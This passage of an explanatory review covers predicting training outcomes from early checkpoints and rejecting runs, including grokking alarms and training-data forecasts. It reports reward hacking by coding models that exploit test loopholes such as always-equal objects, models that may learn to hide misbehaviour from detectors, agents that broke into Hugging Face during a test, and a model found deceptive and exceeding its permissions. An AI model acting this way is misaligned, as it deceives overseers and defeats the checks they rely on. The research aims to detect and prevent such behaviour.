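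The matched checkpoints come from between step 230,000, which is 35% of the way through pre-training, and step 656,000, the end. For a run that reached the chosen loss only at the end, the two checkpoints are the same, so its two scores should agree whatever happened earlier. The experiment doesn't show what the ranking looked like after the first few per cent of training, so it doesn't establish that a run's strategy is determined near the start.

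Differences between runs may appear sooner. Yang and Park drew the networks' internal maps of the cities at ten checkpoints, and each run's map took on a distinctive shape early and kept it. But this is a judgement by eye, and nobody knows which features of a map make it useful for the angle task. A better test would be to fine-tune every run from around step 20,000 (3% of pre-training) and see whether the results predict the final ranking. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that noise in later training couldn't change the outcome. Testing that would require training copies of the same checkpoint with different data orders.

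### Learning from a short trial

After only 4% of fine-tuning, or about 1,300 steps, accuracy on familiar angle questions already put the networks roughly in order. Most networks were good at these questions by the end, so how fast a network learned them was more revealing than its final accuracy. Pre-training loss curves had failed to separate the same networks over hundreds of thousands of steps.

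The outcome depended mostly on the pre-trained network, so this speed doesn't mean that the first steps of fine-tuning decided it. When fine-tuning was repeated, differences between pre-training runs accounted for about 90% of the variation in a sample chosen to include good and bad runs, and 74% in a random sample.

A variation on the trial made the difference clearer. A network with a poor map can still learn the familiar angle questions by distorting the map to fit them, so the researchers added a penalty during fine-tuning that slowed changes to the internal activations. Networks with poor maps then did poorly even on familiar questions, and final accuracy on those questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. This accuracy distinguished the networks that generalised from the rest with an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen network from the first group scores higher than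 one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Measuring accuracy on familiar questions requires no out-of-distribution questions, but this predictor still needs to be tested on held-out runs.

A short trial uses little enough compute to repeat during pre-training, because 1,300 steps is 0.2% of a full pre-training run. The matched-loss experiment suggests that trials from unfinished networks can work, although it used much longer trials and scored them on the cross-region questions. Nobody has shown that a short trial on an early checkpoint predicts the final ranking. A developer would also need to know what the model will later have to learn, because a network that suits one task may not suit another.

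### Moving a good representation into a bad run

The trials suggest that a network's internal map of the cities determines how well it will generalise. Yang and Park tested this in a separate version of the experiment by supplying each city's true coordinates to the network's internal layers throughout both stages of training. Generalisation rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates between cities.

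They also copied a map from one of the three best runs into two bad ones, using a method called representation distillation. It adds a term to the loss:

‖h<sub>5</sub>(x; θ) − h<sub>5</sub>(x; θ<sub>teacher</sub>)‖²

Here h<sub>5</sub> is the activations after the fifth of the network's six layers on input *x*, θ is the weights of the bad network, and θ<sub>teacher</sub> is the weights of the good one. The term pulls the bad network's activations towards the good network's, first during extra pre-training and then throughout fine-tuning. The two bad networks finally scored 0.28 and 0.27, compared with less than 0.10 after ordinary fine-tuning.

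Training the bad networks to imitate the good network's predictions had no such effect. It raised how often they agreed with the good network on the most likely next character from 81% to 83% or 84%, but they still scored only 0.07 after fine-tuning. Two networks can therefore behave much alike in pre-training yet perform very differently after fine-tuning, which explains why behavioural tests were so uninformative.

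The transplant only partly worked. When the researchers removed the pull during fine-tuning, one network reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other scored 0.10, so the borrowed map apparently didn't last without the pull. Even with it, both networks stayed well below the good one, which had scored at least 0.40.

They repeated the test with the Pythia language models, using ten pre-training seeds at each of two sizes. The models were trained on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. The test asked which country a person lives in when the models had seen only the two separate facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten seeds scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at 160 million weights, and between 0.30 and 0.54 at 410 million, so the pre-training seed seems to matter here too.

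The worst of the smaller models scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 when the researchers pulled its activations towards those of a stronger model. Some of the gain came from limiting how much the activations changed, because a control that pulled them towards the model's own earlier state gave 0.256. Among models with 410 million weights, pulling activations near the end of the network towards a stronger model's raised one weak model's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Pulling activations in earlier layers added little beyond the control.

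The Pythia results support the idea that internal representations affect what fine-tuning can achieve. They don't show that anyone could have predicted the result of fine-tuning from an early checkpoint, because the researchers used finished models and chose which ones to copy from by fine-tuning them first. One model they copied from had scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, among the lowest at its size, and did well only when they limited changes to its activations, so which runs look good can depend on how they are fine-tuned.

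### Warnings of grokking

Ranking finished networks doesn't help someone with a single run tell whether it is about to change. Xu (2026) addresses this case in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, saying that loss and accuracy give no advance warning of grokking, but that in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic the curvature of the loss surface rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised.

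An alarm also has to avoid false positives. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested one on networks learning modular addition. At every step, they recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. Over short stretches of training, they fitted a simple rule for how these probabilities changed from step to step. A poor fit suggested that the network was changing in a new way. The alarm went off when the fitting error stayed above ten times the run's usual level for two stretches in a row.

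The researchers tried this on new seeds. Five of the runs grokked and 12 did not. The table includes two other alarm settings, which needed only a single bad stretch to trigger.

| Alarm setting | Grokking runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the usual error, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Ten times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Twenty times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With the main setting, the alarm typically came 1,068 steps before the network generalised, but six of the ten alarms were false. On an earlier group of seeds, the same setting produced almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs. The AUC on the new seeds was about 0.93, which means that the grokking runs usually had higher scores than the others when all the runs were compared afterwards. But someone watching a single run has to choose a threshold in advance. Wang and colleagues describe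 their signal as a way to find moments worth inspecting, not as a universal early warning.

A measure that works on one task may be of little use on another. On modular addition, Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss began falling thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted it to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers are both odd or both even. On that task, it began falling only about 50 epochs before the test loss, in runs that could take more than 9,000 epochs to generalise.

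Their main experiment found a much earlier change. They copied a run at many points during the long wait before generalisation, briefly raised or lowered weight decay, and trained each copy until it generalised. In one run, changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. After epoch 5,500, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner, and weaker weight decay delayed it. Around the same time, the loss barriers between the altered and unaltered networks fell towards zero.

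From then on, a small disturbance mostly affected when the network generalised and had little effect on which basin it ended in. Test accuracy was still no better than guessing, so the solution was becoming settled long before it was visible. But Lin and Wang could see this only by training 3,310 altered copies of that one run, which means this finding doesn't help with forecasting.

Forecasts of grokking may also have few uses outside such tasks. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

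### A sign that precedes reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs a score, called a reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model that writes programs might exploit flaws in the tests used to check them. If real solutions and tricks both pass the tests, both strategies fit the training signal, and the developer needs better tests to distinguish them.

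Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a sign that appears before hacking begins. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a language model for programming, with a test program that had three known loopholes. One let the model pass every comparison by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, checked whether the programs worked. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

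At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed collection of such hacks and asked whether each program solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether a particular trick would let it pass. Two other language models graded the replies. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions well.

On average across runs, the score passed 35% at about step 124, 40 steps before hacks reached 25% of the model's own programs at about step 164. Hacks later levelled off near 65%. Step 124 is hardly early, since the researchers treat step 200 as a late checkpoint, but it leaves time to fix the tests before hacking becomes common.

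Questioning the model directly revealed more than reading its reasoning did. About a third of the model's recognition of the hacks didn't appear in the reasoning it wrote while programming. Probes of its activations detected the same abilities a few steps before the questions did, but the researchers built those probes from the model at step 200, so nobody could have used them during the original run. The questions don't have this problem, but they require a collection of hacks, and a developer who has one could also close the loopholes.

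### Whether both simply rise with time

The PRIME score and the hack rate both rise during training, so one will appear to lead the other if it crosses its threshold first, and the thresholds of 35% and 25% are somewhat arbitrary. If every run started to hack at about the same step, the step number alone would also predict hacking.

Beigi and colleagues address part of this objection. They took 200 checkpoints from before hacking became established and grouped them by their current hack rate and PRIME score. The table shows each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

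| Hack rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

In every row, a higher score goes with more hacking later. Models that hardly hacked but had a high score later hacked more than models that were already hacking but had a low score. The score therefore helps predict later hacking better than the current hack rate does alone.

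The PRIME score may still add no information beyond the step number. A model at step 20 and a model at step 130 might both have hack rates below 5%, but the second is much closer to the point where hacking usually takes off. It would probably also have the higher PRIME score because it has trained for longer, so a table that grouped the checkpoints by step instead of by score could look much the same. Comparing different runs at the same step would settle this by showing whether those with higher scores start hacking sooner, but the study doesn't report such a comparison.

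Other experiments in the study show that the score reflects more than elapsed training time. The researchers copied the model at step 180, when it was already hacking, and continued training the copies with different rewards. With random rewards, the PRIME score fell from 74% to about 15% within 70 steps, while with the flawed tests it stayed high. In three further copies, they closed two of the loopholes and left a different one open each time. The model's recognition of the remaining loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that loophole. These copies all started from the same step, so elapsed time can't explain why they came to use different loopholes.

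However, a high score doesn't always mean that hacking will follow. In a copy of the model rewarded by the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3% while the PRIME score stayed at about 73%. The high score was still a partly valid warning, because when the researchers brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps instead of the original 164.

The score also did not rank different models by how much they hacked. An 8-billion-weight Llama model had the highest score at the end of training, 82%, but a hack rate of 48%, while the Qwen model scored 78% and had a hack rate of 65%. The three questions test whether a model understands a trick, and a model can understand one without using it. Using the score as an alarm would require knowing how often it rises in runs where the model never hacks, and Beigi and colleagues do not report this false-alarm rate.

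## Stopping or rejecting a run early

A developer with an imperfect early sign of a network's generalisation strategy still has to decide whether to stop the run or let it finish. Researchers have stopped runs early for years, but usually because the network was doing badly on familiar data, not because they disliked its strategy.

### Stopping on validation scores

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times across four language tasks. Runs on the same task differed only in their data order and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed, finishing no better than if they had always given the most common answer. These failures were often recognisable during the first of the three epochs. The ranking of runs partway through that epoch also correlated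 strongly with their final ranking. On the largest dataset, a strong correlation took two epochs to appear.

They used this in a simple rule. Start *t* runs, score them all on validation data (held-out examples like those in the training set) after a fraction *f* of training, and finish only the best *p*. If a full run takes *s* steps, the total cost is

(*tf* + *p*(1 − *f*))*s*

On a paraphrase recognition task, the best way to use the compute for 20 full runs was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of training, and finish the other 11 (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). The developer can then choose among 41 seeds instead of 20 with the same compute. On three of the four tasks, the best time to stop runs was after 20% to 30% of training.

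The gains over finishing every run were "small but reasonably consistent". Dodge and colleagues chose the settings and measured the gains on the same runs, so the gains may be even smaller in practice. They also reported the same validation score they had used to pick the best model. One validation set has only 277 examples, so chance can easily change a model's accuracy by almost three points, and part of the best model's lead would probably disappear on new examples.

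Successive halving, one of the methods behind this rule, makes several cuts instead of one:

1. Start 16 runs and train each for a sixteenth of the full length.
2. Stop the half with the worst scores.
3. Train the others until they have had twice as much training, and stop the worst half again.
4. Repeat until one run is left, and finish it.

The first round uses as much compute as one full run, and each of the four later rounds uses half as much, so the total is three full runs instead of 16. However, the first round eliminates the most runs on the least evidence. Half the runs stop after 6% of training, and these may include one that starts slowly but would have finished best.

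Evidence is mixed on whether a run could be rejected before its first step, on the basis of its initial weights. Dodge and colleagues found that some sets of initial weights for the classifier, which has only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, did well on several tasks. One set came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. When Yang and Park varied the initial weights of whole networks, they found no sign that some were generally better.

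### Why validation scores are not enough

Validation scores are useful for deciding which runs to stop early because the developer wants a high final score on the same kind of data. They would have been a poor way to filter out reliance on word overlap among the 100 BERT runs, whose MNLI scores were nearly equal. Stopping the lowest-scoring runs might have helped a little, because the cluster that relied most on word overlap scored half a point lower on MNLI, but there was no such difference on CoLA.

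Ranking the runs by their scores on a diagnostic set instead works only if the early ranking resembles the final one. Dodge and colleagues showed this resemblance only for validation scores. On the task of turning statements into questions, many networks that eventually learned the hierarchical rule scored badly on the diagnostic set for much of training, so successive halving based on those scores could have stopped them in its first round.

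Another problem is that these methods only compare runs with each other, so they always keep at least one. If every run has learned the shortcut, the method returns the shortcut model with the best score. A developer who considers some strategies unacceptable needs a fixed standard that every run could fail.

The methods also need many runs to compare, and a developer pre-training a very large model may be able to afford only one at a time.

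### What a check costs and what it misses

Suppose that a developer trains one run at a time, checks it against a fixed standard, and starts again with a new seed whenever a run fails. Let *b* be the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs that the check catches, *a* the share of good runs that it wrongly rejects, and *f* the fraction of training completed before the check. The probability that a run passes is

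*q* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *d*)

The share of accepted runs that are bad is *b*(1 − *d*)/*q*. The expected compute, measured in full runs and excluding the check itself, is 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Suppose 20 of 100 runs are bad, and a check catches 16 of them but wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 good ones. That leaves 76 accepted runs, of which 4 (5.3%) are bad, compared with 20% without a check. The check rejects 24 runs, or about 0.32 per accepted run. Each rejection wastes a tenth of a run if the check comes a tenth of the way through training, and a whole run if it comes at the end.

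| Check | Accepted runs that are bad | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% |
| At 10% of training, catches 80% of bad runs | 5.3% | 3% |
| At the end, catches 80% | 5.3% | 32% |
| At 10% of training, catches 40% | 14.3% | 2% |
| At 10% (catches 40%), then at the end (catches 80%) | 3.6% | 27% |

Every check in the table wrongly rejects 10% of good runs. An early check as accurate as the late one would be better, but early checks are likely to be less accurate, so the choice is often between a cheap check that misses most bad runs and an expensive one that catches most of them. With these numbers, the late check costs about 0.30 of a run more than the weak early one and lowers the share of bad models by nine percentage points. The late check is therefore worth the money if accepting a bad model does more damage than the cost of about 3.3 full training runs. The damage could easily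 be greater than that for a model that many people will use.

If the two checks' errors are independent, using both gives fewer bad models than the late check alone and uses less compute. An early check that catches only bad runs the late one would have caught anyway can still save compute. The extra compute then falls to 24%, but 5.8% of the accepted models are bad, slightly more than with the late check alone, because the early check rejects additional good runs without catching any additional bad ones.

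False alarms matter more when bad runs are rare. In the example, a third of the rejected runs were good. If only 1% of runs were bad and the check were equally accurate, more than nine in ten of the rejected runs would be good. Few real signs of a coming change have known error rates. The grokking alarm went off in half of the runs that never grokked.

### When new seeds don't help

The calculation assumes that each new run independently has the same 20% chance of being bad. If the failure is structural, that assumption is wrong, and the check can become useless.

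Suppose that 20% of setups produce only bad runs and the other 80% produce only good ones. A developer with a bad setup keeps trying new seeds until a run passes the check. Each run has a one-in-five chance of passing, so this takes five runs on average. Every setup therefore eventually produces an accepted model, and 20% of those models are bad, the same share as with no check. The extra compute also rises from 3% to 9%.

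The developer can avoid this by treating the rejections as evidence about the setup. After one rejection, the probability that the setup is bad rises from 20% to 67%. After two in a row, it is 94%, and changing the data or the training settings makes more sense than trying a third seed. This again assumes that the check's errors are independent from run to run. If something harmless about a good setup triggers a false alarm in every run, rejections after the first add no information.

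Repeated rejection also selects for runs that pass the check, which are not always good runs. Under the original assumptions, the accepted run has a 5.3% chance of being bad, no matter how many runs were rejected before it. But the check has already missed the problem in any bad run that was accepted, so repeating the same check may not catch it.

The problem grows when the developer adjusts the setup after each rejection. An adjustment can make the next run pass by removing the shortcut or by changing it so that the check no longer detects it, and each new adjustment is another chance for the second outcome. For example, someone who keeps adding HANS-like sentences to the training data may produce a network that has learned the HANS templates but still relies on word overlap elsewhere.

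In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that when developers respond to each failure with more safety training, the model can become fitted to the tests that found the failures, and may even learn to hide its misbehaviour. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) say that adding a reward-hacking detector to the reward may teach a model to hack in ways the detector misses. Rejecting a few whole runs should be a much weaker pressure than either, because the check affects only which run is kept, not how its weights change at each step. A developer could measure the effect by keeping a second diagnostic set, built differently, that is never used to reject runs.

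### Where to restart

After rejecting a run, a developer might hope to save compute by going back to one of its checkpoints instead of to the beginning. Instability analysis suggests when this will fail. The argument is an inference, not an experimental result, and it has three premises:

1. The checkpoint comes after the onset of stability for this setup.
2. The new run differs from the old one only in its SGD noise.
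3. The basin carries the strategy.

The new run should end in the same basin as the rejected run would have, by the definition of the onset, and with the same strategy, by the third premise. Restarting would then waste compute, and the check might miss the same problem the second time.

To have a real chance of a different outcome, the developer has to restart from before the onset of stability or change something other than the noise. Restarting from the beginning often takes little extra compute. ResNet-20 became stable 3% of the way through training on CIFAR-10, so restarting it from the beginning adds at most 3% of a run compared with restarting just before the onset. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure is 20%, so the later restart could save more. But stability develops gradually, so a run restarted just before the onset may have only a small chance of a different outcome.

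The third premise is the weakest. BERT models in the same cluster varied widely on HANS, and OLMo3-32B repeatedly gained and lost its ability to resist a tempting sequence late in pre-training. Where behaviour changes that easily, a late restart might fix it without leaving the basin, and trying a neighbouring checkpoint would take even less compute. But further training could bring the problem back just as easily.

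The argument covers only random noise, so its second premise does not apply when the developer changes the data. New examples that contradict the unwanted strategy may still lead the network to a different one, though the critical-period experiments suggest that this becomes harder as training continues. A developer who trains on examples from the diagnostic set will need a new diagnostic set.

For a fine-tuned model, the developer has to choose whether to repeat the fine-tuning or the pre-training. Repeating the fine-tuning might have fixed some of the BERT models' failures on HANS, but probably not the failure on passives, which all 100 runs shared. A developer with one of Yang and Park's bad networks would usually have needed to start again from a different pre-trained network.

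### Simulating reward hacking before training

A developer could avoid some of these restarts by rejecting a setup before training starts. Deng and colleagues attempt this for reward hacking in models that learn to program. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are hacks, and try to predict that step for a given training recipe. A recipe is the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate.

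They first collected 325 reinforcement learning runs under 33 recipes, using two sizes of the Qwen3 language model (0.6 and 4 billion weights) and about 1,000 programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said that a function would test the model's program but didn't show that function. The model could earn the full reward by writing its own version that accepted wrong answers. In the remaining runs, the model could earn the reward by memorising the example answers in the prompt.

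The starting model's tendency to hack poorly predicted when the onset of hacking would occur during training. One model that hacked more before training reached the onset later than one that hacked less. The same starting model also reached it at very different times under different training recipes.

The simulator leaves out the network's weights altogether. For each problem, it stores three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which it estimates from the starting model's answers. It then repeats two steps:

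1. Draw some answers to the next batch of problems according to the current probabilities.
2. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

If P<sub>t</sub> stands for the probabilities at step *t* and B<sub>t</sub> for the answers drawn, the update is roughly

P<sub>t+1</sub> ∝ α(B<sub>t</sub>) · P<sub>t</sub> + β(B<sub>t</sub>)

The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The β term adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The actual program applies the update to the log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The simulator fits α and β to real runs. Because the answers are drawn at random, repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

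For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model that all used one recipe. They then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. The simulated median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across the recipes was 0.85.

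Predictions from five real runs of each recipe matched the other five less accurately than the simulator's did, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. This is partly because runs of the same recipe vary, which makes the median of five a noisy estimate. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, probably because none of its runs reached the onset in the time allowed and all were assigned the last step as their value. Without that recipe, the simulator would still be more accurate, with an error of about 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

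Deng and colleagues then designed several problem orders by hand to delay hacking, used the simulator to pick the four that looked best, and trained real models on them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four simpler orders, and before then the models were slightly better at writing correct programs. However, the simpler orders included one that put the most hackable problems first. The researchers also don't report real runs with the designs that looked worse in simulation, so the benefit may have come as much from designing the orders by hand as from using the simulator to choose among them.

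The result also qualifies the advice on restarting. Instability analysis compares random shuffles of the data, not deliberately chosen orders. In these runs, putting easy problems first made hacking take over sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. A developer who rejects a run may therefore be able to change the outcome by reordering the same data systematically.

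The ten runs used to fit the simulator took about 133 GPU hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. Simulation therefore saves compute once it replaces three full runs of the larger model, not counting the compute used to sample the starting model's answers. That sampling is not trivial, because the researchers drew 1,024 answers to each problem, about a million in all, but they had to do it only once for each starting model.

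The simulator predicts how a recipe will usually behave, based on other runs on the same pool of problems. It doesn't examine a run's own checkpoints, so it can't determine whether that particular run should be stopped or rejected. It also needs a detector that recognises the hacks, so it wouldn't warn of a loophole that nobody had found. Even if hacking starts late under a recipe, it still happens unless the developer stops the run in time.

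### Forecasting from the training data

Chen and colleagues study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reading the examples often doesn't reveal whether a narrow flaw in them, like the insecure code that Wen and colleagues used, will make a model misbehave more widely. Chen's group built more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and excessive flattery. Each question is whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour.

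To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of misbehaviour, with one bad option per question. They counted an increase in misbehaviour if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

Their best forecaster combines four numbers, all available before fine-tuning:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in other fine-tuning runs;
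- how consistently the new dataset encourages it, as judged by a language model that searches the data;
- how strongly the dataset encourages any of the 16 kinds;
- how often the model already chooses the bad option.

A logistic regression, which turns weighted inputs into a probability, learned how much weight to give each number. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster hadn't seen. The forecaster's AUC was 0.80, and its accuracy was 69.7% when half the test cases were bad. Leading language models given the same kind of information and asked for a probability did much worse, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

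Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, with an AUC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor. Chen and colleagues measured their mean squared error at 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. About 22% of the test cases were bad, so answering "22%" every time would have given an error of about 0.17. A developer comparing a risk with a cost needs usable probabilities as well as a good ranking.

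Suppose a forecaster caught 70% of bad datasets and wrongly rejected 30% of good ones, roughly in line with the 69.7% accuracy. If 20% of datasets were bad, 9.7% of the accepted ones would be bad. That is better than the weak early check in the table, and no training would be wasted. But the forecaster would reject 38% of all datasets, and nearly two thirds of those would be harmless. This might be acceptable if the developer inspects and edits the rejected datasets instead of discarding them.

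Chen and colleagues tried such editing on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset for training assistants. A language model used the forecasts to help choose which examples to remove. In multiple-choice tests, this led to the least added misbehaviour, or tied for the least, in all four models they fine-tuned. The advantage was unclear when they tested one of the models in open-ended conversations, and results were mixed when they compared the method with randomly deleting the same number of examples.

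The forecasts are for a dataset and a model and do not compare one seed with another. The experiments cover only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work extend the idea to pre-training and reinforcement learning, where developers might not need to finish every run if they could forecast results from early checkpoints.

### What developers do

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was also concerned by evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over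 cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as planning smaller-scale training and evaluations first, partly to gather evidence of alignment. Like *SimHack*, this plan uses small runs to judge a large one before it starts. It doesn't forecast from the large run's own early checkpoints.

OpenAI monitors models while they train. Help Net Security reports that automated systems check for signs such as unauthorised access and attempts to get around safeguards. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A model with access to tools can do harm before its training ends, so an alert can be a reason to stop a run early without any prediction of how the finished model will behave.

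In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as the eventual aim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, adds that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run.

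The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as cleaning the training data, penalising reward hacks, isolating the models and automatically pausing a run after an urgent alert. These measures concern the conditions of training and the model's behaviour at the time. None requires predicting the finished model's strategy from an early checkpoint, although a safety case could in principle include such a prediction.

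OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a late check. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI's internal tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond what it had permission to do. The company had planned to release it in October. By the time of the check, it had already paid for most or all of the training, as in the table row where the check comes at the end.

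OpenAI has since added a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Such evidence could reveal a problem sooner, but a model that behaves well at one checkpoint can still change before the next.

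OpenAI may not have to repeat all of GPT-6.1 Astra's training. It hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model and is investigating what caused Astra's deception and overreach, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. Reusing the base model makes sense if these problems came from post-training, but if the base model makes them likely, new post-training could produce them again.
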